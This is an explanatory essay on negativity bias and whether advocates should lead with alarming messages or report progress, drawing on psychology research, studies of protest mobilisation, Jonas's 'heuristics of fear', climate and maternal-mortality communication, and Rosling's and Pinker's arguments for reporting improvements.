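# Why alarming risk messages draw a stronger response than good news, and what this does to public mobilisation

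## Alarming messages, good news and the steps from hearing to acting

People tend to notice, repeat and believe news of danger more readily than news of safety or progress. Many advocates who want the public to act on climate change, an epidemic or a risky new technology therefore conclude that they should lead with alarming messages, which mainly warn that a serious danger exists or is growing. They say little about progress because they expect good news to make their supporters relax. Others reply that people join a cause when they can see it working, and that advocates who keep quiet about success lose the public's trust once the public finds out.

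The dispute is about whether bad news has an advantage over good news and, if so, whether advocates should act on it. An answer to one question does not settle the other. Someone could believe that alarming messages nearly always attract more attention and still advise a campaign to publish its successes, because a campaign needs much more than attention. Alarming messages might also have no special advantage and still be the right ones to lead with, because the danger is real and people have not heard of it.

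### Negativity bias

Negativity bias is the tendency for bad things to affect attention, memory or judgement more than equally large good things. Psychologists had found separate examples of it for decades before two independent teams published long reviews in 2001 that presented it as a general principle.

*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) argues that bad things have bigger, steadier, wider or longer-lasting effects than good things of the same type. For example, it reports that losing $50 upsets people more than gaining $50 pleases them, even though the sums are equal. It also cites a diary study by Sheldon, Ryan and Reis, in which a bad day affected how people felt the next day but a good day made no noticeable difference. On this account, it takes several good things to outweigh one bad thing of equal size.

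Gains and losses of money are easy to match in size, but nearly all other good and bad events are hard to match. The same review discusses lottery winners, who soon got used to their luck, and people paralysed in accidents, who adapted much more slowly. Baumeister and colleagues concede that nobody can show that a lottery win is as large an event as paralysis. The same problem arises with news, where it is hard to say how many new wind farms are as good as one flood is bad. A finding that readers prefer the flood story is therefore not enough to show a bias, because the flood may matter more.

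Baumeister and colleagues began with about 100 replies to an email they had sent to a mailing list of psychologists, ran no systematic search, and cared more about breadth than about the strength of the evidence on any one topic. Their review therefore gives good support to the claim that bad things affect people more strongly than good things in many areas of life, but much less to any claim about the size of the difference in a particular area, such as newspapers. They looked for exceptions, and hoped to find some because exceptions would have made for a more interesting theory. The nearest they came was optimism, since people generally expect good things of the future. This makes it harder to apply the review to warnings, which are about the future. But they add that people who face a specific and imminent decision again seem keener to avoid the bad outcome than to secure the good one.

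Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, start at the dinner table. A cockroach that briefly touches a good meal makes it inedible, and no food exists that would make a plate of cockroaches appetising by touching it. They divide the bias into four forms:

- Potency: a bad thing has more effect than a good thing of the same objective size.
- Steeper gradients: bad things get worse, as they come closer, faster than good things get better. Rozin and Royzman call the evidence for this minimal.
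- Differentiation: people draw finer distinctions among bad things and have more words for them.
- Dominance: a mixture of good and bad comes out worse than the sum of its parts.

They think dominance is the most robust of the four forms, and they use another example about money to distinguish it from potency. Suppose that losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good. A person who does both on the same day ought to end up feeling neutral. If that person feels worse off, the cause is dominance. This form should most interest people who write about dangers, because most honest reports on a danger mix good and bad news. An example of potency comes from politics. Bloom and Price found that economic downturns reduced the vote for the president's party in American elections, while upturns had almost no effect on it.

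Neither review supports the idea that bad always beats good. Rozin and Royzman call the bias "far from universal" and point out that people use positive words more often than negative ones in many languages. They draw on an explanation from the psychologist Guido Peeters and his colleagues: bad events are rarer than good ones but more urgent, so it makes sense to expect the good while watching for the bad. A later review by Kauschke and colleagues, according to *Implicit Negativity Bias Leads to Greater Loss Aversion and Learning during Decision-Making*, concluded that the bias does not always arise and that a positive bias sometimes takes its place. However, in the British Psychological Society interview *‘Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things’*, one of the 2001 reviewers still knew of no genuine exception when all else is equal, though it seldom is with news.

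### From hearing to acting

Advocates care about the community, but almost all of this research concerns individuals reacting to single things. *Negative emotions concentrate while positive emotions diffuse in football fan rivalries* points out that researchers know much less about how such reactions add up across a community.

For a warning to change policy, people have to notice it, some of them have to pass it on, and those who hear it have to believe it and feel something about it. A few then have to act, and finally policymakers have to feel the pressure. Persuasion researchers have long divided the process into steps like these. UNC's *Information Processing Paradigm* lists attention, comprehension and acceptance, while *Development action with informed and engaged societies* describes twelve steps identified by the social psychologist William McGuire. Researchers have to check each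 step separately because the same feature of a message can help at one step and hurt at another. Fright, for example, might get a warning noticed but also make people less willing to believe it.

An invented example shows how a message that draws more attention can lead to less action. Suppose an alarming message and a hopeful one each go to 10,000 people, and 3,000 notice the alarming one while 2,000 notice the hopeful one. If 60% of those who notice either message believe it, the alarming message has 1,800 believers and the hopeful one 1,200. If 2% of the alarmed believers and 4% of the hopeful ones then act, the alarming message produces 36 active people and the hopeful one 48. But if only 2.5% of the hopeful believers act, the hopeful message produces 30, fewer than the alarming one. An experiment that measures only clicks on headlines can't show an advocate which message would lead more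 people to act.

The largest drop in numbers between hearing a message and acting on it seems to come in the later steps. Mobilisation means people taking part in collective action: signing petitions, giving money, protesting, voting on the issue or contacting officials. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join social movements, describes a study by Klandermans and Oegema of the Dutch peace movement. Of the people they sampled, 74% opposed the stationing of cruise missiles in the Netherlands, and 4% went to the large demonstration against it. To attend, sympathisers needed contact with the movement, a belief that the demonstration would have some effect, acquaintances who were also going, and no illness or work to prevent them. Klandermans therefore separates consensus mobilisation, which is persuading people to support a movement's aims and methods, from action mobilisation,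 which is getting them to take part. Alarming messages by their nature contribute mostly to consensus mobilisation.

It is hard to get even willing people to sign a petition. In a later study of a petition against the missiles, Oegema and Klandermans found that 18.2% of the people who had meant to sign changed their minds within months, and that 14.8% of the rest never signed. Together, these groups made up about three in ten of those who had meant to sign, although signing takes almost no effort. The people who did not sign were less committed, and had less support from the people around them or less contact with others who had signed.

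The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 is a sharper test, because residents had already been alarmed. More than 150,000 of them temporarily left their homes. Some formed an organisation to stop the plant from restarting and to monitor the clean-up. Of the residents who agreed with those goals, 13% took part in its activities. Walsh and Warland asked the others why they had not. The most common answer, given by 26%, was that they did not know the organisation existed, and 18% mentioned family and personal preoccupations. Only 4% denied the problem was serious, and 5% thought other people could do the job.

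Those two small groups are the closest in the list to complacency, which means doing less about a danger because it seems smaller or already handled. Complacency, which advocates fear good news will cause, explains at most about a tenth of the inaction near Three Mile Island. The answers may understate it, because people do not always know or admit their reasons, and residents who had just fled a reactor were unlikely to call it harmless. But a more alarming message would have done little to mobilise the quarter who had never heard of the organisation.

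Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) observe in *The social psychology of protest* that grievances are more common than protest. Efficacy, the expectation that protest can change conditions or policies, explains part of the difference. Studies regularly find that people who have this expectation are more likely to protest, but cause and effect are hard to separate because taking part in a movement may also strengthen a person's belief that movements work. The steps can also occur in a different order. *Micromobilization* reports interviews with 34 women who had joined a movement, only eight of them on their own initiative. Many attributed joining to a change in their convictions, but for most of them the change came after they had met other members.

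Whether belief leads to action also depends on salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. (Psychologists also use the word for whatever stands out in a scene.) A person can believe everything they hear about melting ice and still rank it below rent, crime and hospital waiting times. Salience especially affects the last step, because an official who doesn't have time for every complaint has reason to start with the issue that voters rank highest.

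### Four kinds of good news

"Good news" covers at least four kinds of message, which people often confuse in the debate. A reassurance is a message that a danger is small or absent. A progress report is a message that a real danger is shrinking. A benefit claim is a message that a technology or policy will do good. An efficacy message is a message that a given action works and that the audience can carry it out.

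One news item can supply all four, as well as an alarming message. On 10 November 2026 the Global Carbon Project, a network of researchers who add up the world's carbon dioxide emissions each year, published *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. The project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% this year, partly because solar and wind power have expanded and partly because the Iran conflict has cut oil use. It also expects emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use to rise, raising the total from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. At this rate, in less than four years the world will use up the amount it can emit and still keep warming to 1.5°C. The wordings below are made up, but the emissions figures are the project's, some of them taken from *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO.

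| Kind of message | The carbon news in that form |
|---|---|
| Alarming message | Carbon dioxide emissions rose again this year, and the world has less than four years' worth left before it passes 1.5°C. |
| Reassurance | Fossil emissions are falling, so climate change is no longer much to worry about. |
| Progress report | Climate change is still dangerous, but fossil emissions fell slightly, and 40 economies have cut theirs over a decade of growth, up from 22 in the decade before. |
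| Benefit claim | New solar and wind power and electric cars will keep a further half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air this year. |
| Efficacy message | Wind power is holding emissions down. Your council votes on a wind farm in March, and residents' letters decided the last vote. |

Some of these five versions are fairer than others. The reassurance is false. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so even a slightly smaller addition makes the problem bigger, and the project's researchers write that the dangerous impacts continue to increase. The progress report needs care for the same reason, because a hasty reader could mistake a smaller yearly addition for a smaller danger. Even that decrease is uncertain, since CSIRO gives a range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. The efficacy message needs to include something the reader can do, which no carbon budget contains, so the council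 and its vote had to come from outside the budget.

Writers made this choice that week. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026*, reported progress but described it as a small reduction in an upward trend, not yet a peak. Euronews used the rest of its headline, after *Fossil fuel emissions are expected to fall in 2026* (2026), to ask why climate experts were not celebrating. The contrast between the two measures had been reversed the year before, when fossil emissions rose by 1.1% while the total stayed flat. The headlines then were Global Carbon Project's *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025) and Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025). The project led with fossil emissions in both years, when the number was bad and when it was good, which is consistent with impartial reporting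 rather than a preference for bad news.

The four kinds of good news should differ in how much complacency they produce. Reassurance encourages it, since people who think a danger is small have no reason to act. An efficacy message should reduce it. The effect of progress reports is disputed, so experimenters have tested it directly on climate change. It is easy to mistake evidence about one kind for evidence about another. A study in which people took fewer precautions after hearing that a hazard was minor doesn't show how people respond to hearing that their precautions are working. If a danger has halved, it may be sensible to move some money and effort elsewhere, but advocates have reason to worry when effort falls faster than the danger does.

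That worry is greatest where nobody can repair a mistake afterwards. Many warnings about artificial intelligence concern an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Baumeister and colleagues explain negativity bias with a similar argument: someone who misses an opportunity may regret it, but someone who ignores a danger even once may die, so evolution favoured those who attended to danger first. They admit that this is speculative. Applied to a whole species, the argument is a good reason to look hard for such dangers. It does not show that frightening people is the best way to get their help, and direct evidence on that question is scarce because nobody has lived through an existential catastrophe. Researchers have to reason from epidemics, floods and reactor accidents, whose survivors they could interview.

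## The case for leading with danger and saying little about progress

Some writers argue that people should heed alarming messages first because a mistake might be impossible to repair. The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) gives this view its most thorough defence. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), he sought an ethics suited to modern technology. Scholars commonly trace the precautionary principle to this book. The principle allows a government to restrict a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm.

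### Jonas's rule

Jonas began with the problem that people can now change the whole planet and affect generations not yet born, but cannot forecast the results nearly so far ahead. Because the stakes are so high and the forecasts so weak, he proposed a pragmatic rule, which Dinneen (2014) quotes in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*: "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". The rule depends on the moral axiom that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole or with what makes people human.

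Jonas's position is stricter than weighing harms against benefits. Multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability can justify a tiny chance of human extinction if the benefit is large enough, but Jonas would refuse that risk whatever the benefit. His argument therefore didn't require the forecast of doom to be probable, and he admitted that the ecological forecasts of his day were uncertain.

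Jonas also thought that people learn what they value by noticing what they recoil from. He called this the "heuristics of fear", a heuristic being a way of finding things out. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he wrote. People fear dying in a nuclear war without effort, but hardly anyone fears in that way for strangers who will live two centuries from now. Jonas argued that people have a duty first to imagine the calamities that might happen to those strangers, and then to let themselves be moved by the thought.

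Jonas argued for alarm because he thought people feel too little about remote dangers, which fits the general optimism about the future that Baumeister and colleagues noted. His case therefore does not rest on negativity bias, since people gripped by every kind of bad news would not need to teach themselves to fear. Jonas admitted that he was one-sided and defended himself with Aristotle's advice to lean away from whichever fault one is more prone to, which he took to be an excessive faith in progress.

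*The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) collects the limits Jonas set to the rule. He thought fear was a useful first word in the search for the good, but not the last. He also thought that people need hope in order to act, and that fear must not grow until it paralyses them. Jonas allowed that hope and daring should lead in some periods, but added that "ours is not one of them."

Jonas also defended people whose warnings don't come true. He argued that they warn of a disaster so that others will prevent it, and that it would be unjust to mock them when it doesn't happen. "To have been wrong may be their merit," he wrote. This is an early statement of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the original warning look exaggerated. But mistaken warnings aren't followed by disaster either, so people who give warnings still have to show that somebody's response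 prevented the disaster.

The rule of giving priority to the prophecy of doom has a more serious problem when every option has its own such prophecy. In 2006 the environmental magazine Grist asked Al Gore, the former US vice-president, whether nuclear power could help against climate change. He answered that building enough reactors to replace a lot of coal would spread the means to make nuclear weapons to far too many places. But burning the coal heats the planet, so the rule does not help anyone choose between the two.

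Jonas wrote mainly about how people should decide, so a minister could follow his rule when licensing a technology and still tell the public about every success. An advocate who uses Jonas to justify a campaign that leads with danger must also claim that audiences won't protect what they do not fear for. Some advocates use the same style of campaign without his reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book on artificial intelligence is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue from confidence that disaster would follow, whereas Jonas argued from uncertainty.

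### Calls for panic and attacks on hope

Climate campaigners have made the claim about audiences most bluntly. In January 2019 the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum, "I want you to panic." The following month the journalist David Wallace-Wells argued in a New York Times essay, *Time to Panic*, that complacency was a bigger political problem than fatalism.

American polls give that comparison some support. In Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism*, the journalist Katarina Zimmer reports that the share of Americans who think it is too late to act on climate change has stayed at around 13% for years. In another poll, 64% were at least somewhat worried about climate change, but fewer than half of those were very worried. Lorraine Whitmarsh, an environmental psychologist, told Zimmer that many people admit the problem is major and expect technology to solve it.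 These figures show there is room for more worry, but not that more worry would lead to more action.

Zimmer's article also describes a survey of Americans who believed that climate change was happening. Respondents reported how hopeful they were and how willing they were to sign petitions, contact officials and support climate policies. People who doubted that others would do their part were more willing than average, and so were people who thought humanity would rise to the occasion. Those who thought nature would take care of the problem, or that humans could do nothing about it, were less willing. The survey measured stated intentions, and the doubt may not have caused the willingness, but the results suggest that a gloomy view of other people is compatible with activism.

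Other writers object more to the demand that everyone offer hope than to hope itself. In *Hope vs Hopium*, a conference paper on climate communication, Gottlieb complains that communicators now pair every troubling finding with an assurance that the shift to clean energy is inevitable. He thinks the shift is far from inevitable, and that "what little progress has been made could easily be unmade". In his view the assurance weakens politics because it hides how much has to change. He also suspects that people denounce "doomers" mainly to shut out those who blame capitalism for the crisis.

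Gottlieb objects to progress reports and reassurances, but he does not want fear for its own sake. He recommends explaining what drives the crisis and where people can influence it, which would be an efficacy message.

Gore's position in 2006 was milder. He told Grist that American audiences needed an "over-representation" of factual presentations on the danger, because "Nobody is interested in solutions if they don't think there's a problem." He expected the mix to change as the country came to accept that the crisis was real. In another interview, with The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, he said he already varied the mix by audience, giving mostly evidence of the danger to people in denial and mostly solutions to people who knew the evidence. His film *An Inconvenient Truth* followed the same order, with the evidence first and ten things for viewers to do at the end. The trailer advertised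 it as the scariest film they would ever see.

### The argument for saying little about progress

Leading with danger and keeping quiet about progress are separate decisions, and Gore made only the first of them. The argument for silence goes like this:

1. People support action against a danger only as long as they think a lot of the danger remains.
2. Progress reports lower their estimate of how much remains, often by more than the danger has shrunk.
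3. Opponents quote progress reports as proof that the warnings were exaggerated or that nobody needs to do any more.
4. Gains are reversible, and a government is more likely to reverse them once the pressure on it has eased.
5. Advocates should therefore say little about progress, or follow every success with a "but".

The argument also assumes, though the people who make it seldom say so, that progress reports lose a campaign more support than they bring in by, for example, persuading new members that it can win. Suppose a group with 1,000 donors announces a success, and 100 of them decide that the job is nearly done and stop giving. Silence would have been better for the group's finances if the announcement brought in 60 new donors, but worse if it brought in 150. Experimenters have tested parts of this trade-off, but counting only the donors who leave cannot settle it.

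Hardly anyone publicly states all five steps of the argument. People who worry about complacency usually state only part of it, and most don't recommend silence about progress.

Tom Hart, who then led the North American arm of the anti-poverty group the ONE Campaign, discussed the risk of publicising progress in a 2019 podcast by FHI 360, a development organisation. His host credited advocates with helping to raise the billions of dollars that halved malaria deaths, then asked whether publicising such gains leads to a complacency that could undo them. The two also considered whether the last stretch of the UN's development goals would be the hardest. A group like ONE can't easily stay silent about progress, because taxpayers want to know that aid works, but each proof that it works also makes the remaining problem look smaller.

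A message can report progress and then warn of the dangers that remain. The physician David Wohl did this in *Dear AIDS Activist, Now's Not The Time For Complacency* (HIV Plus, 2017). He began with effective and convenient treatment, a fall in new American diagnoses and serious research towards a cure. He then turned to the very high rates at which young black men in the South were still acquiring HIV, the threat to federal funding and the persecution of drug users in Eastern Europe, and begged activists not to be "dulled by success".

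Wohl thought that this had already happened, and that doctors had taken over the public advocacy activists once did. He based this on conferences he had attended, including one in Paris that summer where he found the activists "either bumbling or distracted". He also remarked that AIDS activism had become less fashionable as other causes multiplied, which could explain the quiet even if the remaining activists were not complacent. The letter is candid about progress even though Wohl feared its effects.

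Deep Green Resistance's *Celebrate achievements, or be lulled by hope?* (2015) comes from a radical environmental group that has recommended sabotage of the oil industry as a model. Its members admitted that activists need encouragement to keep going and should celebrate when they complete a step in their own strategy. But they warned that "It is dangerous to confuse things-getting-slightly-less-bad with actual victory." They were worried by news that carbon emissions had levelled off for a single year. They had some reason for caution, since fossil emissions reached a record high in 2025.

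These activists accept efficacy messages but distrust progress reports, a distinction that is more useful than a general rule against good news. They would tell members that a blockade worked, but would play down a small improvement in global statistics that the blockade did not cause.

The claim that gains are reversible is also a weaker argument for saying little about progress than it seems. If a government is about to cut a successful HIV programme, campaigners will want voters to know that it works. Wohl's letter needed the good news because funding cuts are more alarming when people know what the money has achieved.

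### How often advocates hold back good news

The best-known attempt to keep progress quiet concerns women who die in pregnancy or childbirth. In April 2010 The Lancet published a study led by researchers at the University of Washington, who estimated 342,900 such deaths worldwide in 2008, down from 526,300 in 1980. Deaths per 100,000 live births fell by about 40% over the same period, from 422 to 251. Campaigners and UN agencies had cited about 500,000 deaths a year for decades.

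Alongside the study, the journal's editor, Richard Horton, disclosed that people had asked him to delay it, some of them before the researchers had submitted it. Himowitz (2010), an editor at the medical news site MedPage Today, quotes the reasons Horton had heard, which included political damage to campaigns for mothers, confusion with the UN's number, harm to governments' commitments, and an unproductive academic debate while women went on dying. In *Lancet* (2010), an Associated Press story about the study, Horton said that the advocates had wanted him to wait until September, after several important fundraising meetings, but the journal rushed the paper out. "Activists perceive a lower maternal mortality figure as actually diluting their message," he said.

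The story rests entirely on Horton's word, since he named nobody and no advocate confirmed it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Maternal Mortality Mix-Up* (2010) criticises The New York Times for featuring the pressure prominently in a front-page story without finding anyone to confirm that it was a significant problem. Flavia Bustreo, who directed a global partnership for maternal and child health, denied that her group had taken part and welcomed the new figures. Horton had little to gain by inventing the requests, and he had published them in his own journal. But readers cannot tell from his account how many people approached him.

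Beyond this case, the evidence is mostly anecdote and critics' testimony. There seems to be no survey of campaigners about how often they hold back good news, and no systematic count of how often their press releases mention it. A researcher could do such a count fairly easily by choosing a problem that official statistics show to be shrinking, collecting ten years of press releases from the groups that work on it, and checking how many give the trend.

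After the Lancet affair, the British science writer Ridley wrote that he now saw the practice everywhere. He also blamed journalists, who rarely challenge claims of urgency and deterioration because these get an editor's attention. *Suppressing Good News for Justice*, an article in the American libertarian magazine Reason, reports a defence its writer had heard: "Sometimes you have to shout just to be heard." Hans Rosling and Steven Pinker, who both wrote popular books about human progress, have made similar complaints about campaigners. All these critics believe that the world is in better shape than most people think, so they are more likely to notice when somebody leaves out an improvement than when somebody leaves out a danger.

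People do leave out dangers. Zimmer writes that many climate scientists keep their grim expectations to themselves. When the UN's climate panel concluded that the world would probably fail to hold warming to 1.5°C, many scientists and journalists kept presenting the goal as achievable. Most climate scientists who answered a survey by The Guardian expected at least 2.5°C of warming. Zimmer adds that she was afraid to admit her own pessimism in public. Gottlieb likewise accuses reporters, scientists and journals of toning down their language to avoid scaring people. Nobody has measured whether people leave out dangers more often than they leave out progress.

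### Money, boredom and honest doubt

Advocates who keep quiet about progress may be trying to protect funding rather than prevent public complacency. In 2010, campaigners were asking donors for $20 billion a year for the health of mothers and children, which the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported was $16 billion more than donors were giving. The newspaper explained that donors feel less urgency about a health programme that is succeeding. The advocates reportedly objected to dates that coincided with meetings about money.

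The Associated Press story gives a precedent. For years UN officials had said that more than 40 million people were living with HIV, and when they cut the figure to 33 million, donors began to reconsider their commitments. The donors may have reacted to the smaller epidemic, which would give campaigners a motive to hide good news. But the officials were correcting an overestimate, so the donors may instead have reacted to the error, which would give campaigners a motive to check their figures sooner.

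The fundraising explanation need not be cynical. The $20 billion was for the care of women and children in poor countries, and an advocate who asked The Lancet to wait might have been protecting the clinics, her own salary or both. Her request wouldn't show which. But the explanation concerns health ministers and heads of state at a donors' meeting, not the public. Even if they give less after good news, that would be weak evidence about whether ordinary supporters stop signing petitions.

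Anthony Downs, an American economist, explained the loss of public support without any good news at all. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in most major domestic problems goes through an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. The problem exists, and is often at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also euphoric about how quickly society can solve the problem.
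3. People realise that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others are bored. By now another issue is usually taking over.
5. The problem leaves the centre of attention and returns only in spasms, but the agencies and programmes set up at its height mostly survive.

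Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are no longer exciting. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of his article, notes that in Gallup's polls on the most important problem facing Americans, the economy is a constant concern while most other issues come and go. That fits the cycle, since a bad economy affects nearly everyone.

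If Downs is right, people lose interest while a problem is still largely unsolved, so support doesn't depend on how much danger remains. An advocate who believed him would worry more about boredom and the cost of a solution than about progress reports. More alarm would do little about either, but news of a cheap solution might help with the cost. Downs's second stage also weakens the case for leading with danger alone, because the public he describes is confident that the problem can be solved as well as alarmed by it.

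Downs illustrated the cycle with examples but did not measure it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it on the US government, counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which federal organisations were created, abolished or replaced. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For the environment, 67% of the changes came in the 1970s and the first years of the 1980s. In the five areas where a comparison was possible, organisational activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. The busiest periods came during the height of public concern or just after it.

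Public alarm may be short, but the agencies that governments create in response can outlast it by decades, so a campaign may have good reason to make the most of a brief peak in concern. This is a better defence of alarm than the fear of complacency. However, counts of agency changes are a crude measure. Some peaks in the counts reflect events more than public mood, as in defence, where 61% of the changes came in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood also acknowledge that a government can reorganise an agency without changing what it does.

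Some advocates may say little about progress because they sincerely doubt it, and in 2010 there were grounds for doubt. A commentary in NYU Development Research Institute's *The good news on maternal mortality* objected that the Lancet researchers had used better data than an earlier team, which had estimated 535,900 deaths in 2005, so the gap between the two estimates mixed a real change with a change of method. The objection is fair for the 2005 figure, but the Lancet researchers had also made their own estimate for 1980, and its range of 446,400 to 629,600 deaths does not overlap with their range of 302,100 to 394,300 for 2008.

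The advocacy group Countdown to 2015 published a range of 350,000 to 500,000 deaths a year that same week and stressed how little had improved. Its lower end fell inside the Lancet range, so the two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. In September UN agencies published a new estimate of 358,000 deaths for 2008.

Climate activists more often accept the figures but doubt that they amount to progress. Deep Green Resistance held that the problem still grew in a year when emissions stayed level. Someone who believes this is not hiding a success. Honest doubt and strategic silence look alike to outsiders, but they should differ when the numbers get worse, because an honest doubter would question a sudden rise in deaths as closely as a sudden fall.

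### The charge of manipulation

Gore's opponents soon quoted his remark about over-representation. On 16 May 2006 the climate sceptic Patrick Michaels quoted part of it on Fox News. According to Media Matters (2006), a group that monitors conservative media, he did so to support his claim that people exaggerate global warming. Gore's interviewer wrote to Grist's readers, Fox and Michaels to point out that Michaels had cut the sentence short. Grist complained that Senator Kit Bond later used the same words against Gore, again without their context. Advocates who fear that opponents will quote their good news face a similar risk when they explain why they stress the danger.

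Gore spoke of factual presentations, so his answer to the charge is that he was defending a choice among true statements. The choice was also temporary, and it depended on the audience being wrong to begin with. But a selection of true statements can still mislead, because someone who hears nine real dangers and one real improvement may misjudge the balance. Gore's reply works for listeners who deny the problem, since more evidence of danger moves them closer to the truth, but not for those who already overestimate the danger.

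Gottlieb replies that the real manipulators are the people who soften bad news because they think the public can't take it. He calls this paternalism, and warns that it helps the far right by making climate policy look like the business of an undemocratic elite. This is a strong argument against requiring advocates to sound hopeful. It also counts against silence about progress, since an advocate who withholds a success for fear that supporters will relax has the same low opinion of the public.

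Jonas addressed the question more directly than either of them. He wondered whether leaders might have to use a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that serves the common good, to make people accept a more frugal life. He even considered acting on fear under a mask of hope, which would mean deceiving people with good news. Then he wondered whether this underestimated them: "Perhaps the grim truth can also inspire." Dinneen reads Jonas's talk of lies and tyranny as a warning, meant to persuade people to change freely before anyone could force them.

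None of these replies covers what advocates reportedly asked Horton to do. Campaigners who stress danger leave other people free to publish the good news, but a journal that agrees to hold back a study takes away that freedom and deprives health officials of numbers they need. Horton granted that the advocates meant well, but thought their requests were likely to do far more damage than an open debate. Shetty, a columnist, understood why campaigners might feel financially threatened by a falling death toll, but still wrote that nobody should hide the data.

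## The case for reporting progress openly

Writers who want advocates to publish good news make three separate arguments. The first is about accuracy, because most people think the world is in worse shape than it is. The second is about motivation, because people join efforts that can win. The third is about trust and policy, because proof that a measure worked helps to defend it, and advocates who hide the proof lose credibility when somebody finds it. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. For example, a statistician might want to publish every improvement even if every campaign lost half its members as a result, while a campaign manager might care only about the effect on membership.

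### Accuracy

Hans Rosling (1948–2017), a Swedish doctor and professor of international health, spent decades testing audiences on basic facts about the world. In 2017 two polling firms put twelve of his multiple-choice questions to 12,000 people in 14 countries. One question asked whether the share of the world's population in extreme poverty had almost doubled, stayed about the same or almost halved in 20 years. It had almost halved. On average people got 2.2 of the twelve questions right, according to The New York Review of Books, compared with the four expected from random guessing.

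The same review points out that the right answer was always the one a well-meaning person would hope for, so a pessimist was bound to do badly. Rosling's audiences did much better on a question about what climate experts expect, where the right answer was grim. In *Factfulness* (2018), in a passage reprinted in Then Do Better's *Hans Rosling on Al Gore and fear* (2019), he reported that the share who got it right ranged from 76% in Japan to 94% in Finland, Hungary and Norway. The quiz therefore shows only that people underestimate improvements in poverty, health and education, which is enough to support the argument from accuracy.

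Rosling's advice was to remember that things can be "both bad and better". *The Negativity Instinct*, a page from his foundation Gapminder, explains this as separating a level from a direction of change. Daron Larson's *Practicing Factfulness* retells his favourite comparison, a premature baby in an incubator. After a week she is improving but still critically ill, and nobody would switch the incubator off because she is improving. Similarly, The Lancet's estimate of maternal deaths was terribly high, but the decline was encouraging.

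He wanted people to expect bad news and to ask whether an equally large improvement would have reached them. He thought that balancing gloomy stories with cheerful ones would be as helpful as "balancing too much sugar with too much salt," as quoted in Marianas Variety's *Both bad and better*. He added that some bad news reflects better monitoring of suffering rather than more suffering.

In *The World Might Not Be As Disastrous As We Think It Is*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues that bad things can happen quickly, while improvements take years and seldom make a story on any one day. In almost every year from 1992 to 2015, a majority of Americans told pollsters that crime was rising, while the rate of violent crime fell sharply. Pinker proposes counting how many people are sick, poor or oppressed, and checking whether the numbers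 are going up or down. He defends counting on moral grounds, because it gives every life equal value instead of favouring people who are nearby or photogenic.

Pinker also writes that "intellectuals hate progress", meaning that they scorn the idea that understanding the world can improve it, though they welcome benefits such as anaesthetics. The best example is in *It's Not As Bad As All That*, a friendly review of Pinker's book by the development researcher Kenny. In 2017 the academic and activist David Graeber asked on Twitter for "handy rebuttals" to figures showing falls in poverty, illiteracy and child labour. Conservatives were using the figures to praise free-market reforms, and Graeber thought it highly unlikely that the figures were right. Kenny concludes that Graeber rejected the data because they did not fit his politics. But Graeber also doubted that privatisation had caused the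 improvements, which was a much better objection.

One example does not show that intellectuals as a class hate progress, and it is hard to find any harm that such an attitude has done. Pinker draws on the sociologist Robert Nisbet, who complained in 1980 that intellectuals had given up on progress. The New York Review of Books replies that more than three decades of the most dramatic material progress in history followed. The case for reporting progress accurately does not depend on the charge against intellectuals, since people can be wrong about trends without hating progress.

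Accuracy requires less publicity for good news than its defenders sometimes suppose. Somebody must publish the news, and advocates must not suppress it or leave an audience with a false picture. But a malaria charity need not put falling death rates at the top of every leaflet unless its staff have a reason to think that good news helps.

### Motivation

In *Why we need to highlight stories of progress to build a better future*, published on Sustainability by Numbers, Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a website that charts long-term trends, describes how evidence of progress motivates her own giving. She donates to malaria charities every month. When she sees a chart of falling malaria deaths, she asks whether she can contribute rather than concluding that the job is done. If the line were flat, she would probably spend the money on something else. She suspects that some charities are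 reluctant to admit that trends are improving because they fear people will turn away, but she doubts that good results have this effect.

Ritchie is only one donor, and an unusual one because she studies such charts for a living, but organisers who work with volunteers say much the same. The Commons Social Change Library's *Celebration is an Activist Skill* advises activists to celebrate to build momentum, to learn that fighting is worthwhile and to keep people going until the next win. Its definition of success includes stopping things from getting worse, recruiting people and completing a planned action. It also warns that opponents won't credit a movement with its victories, so those the movement keeps quiet about may be forgotten.

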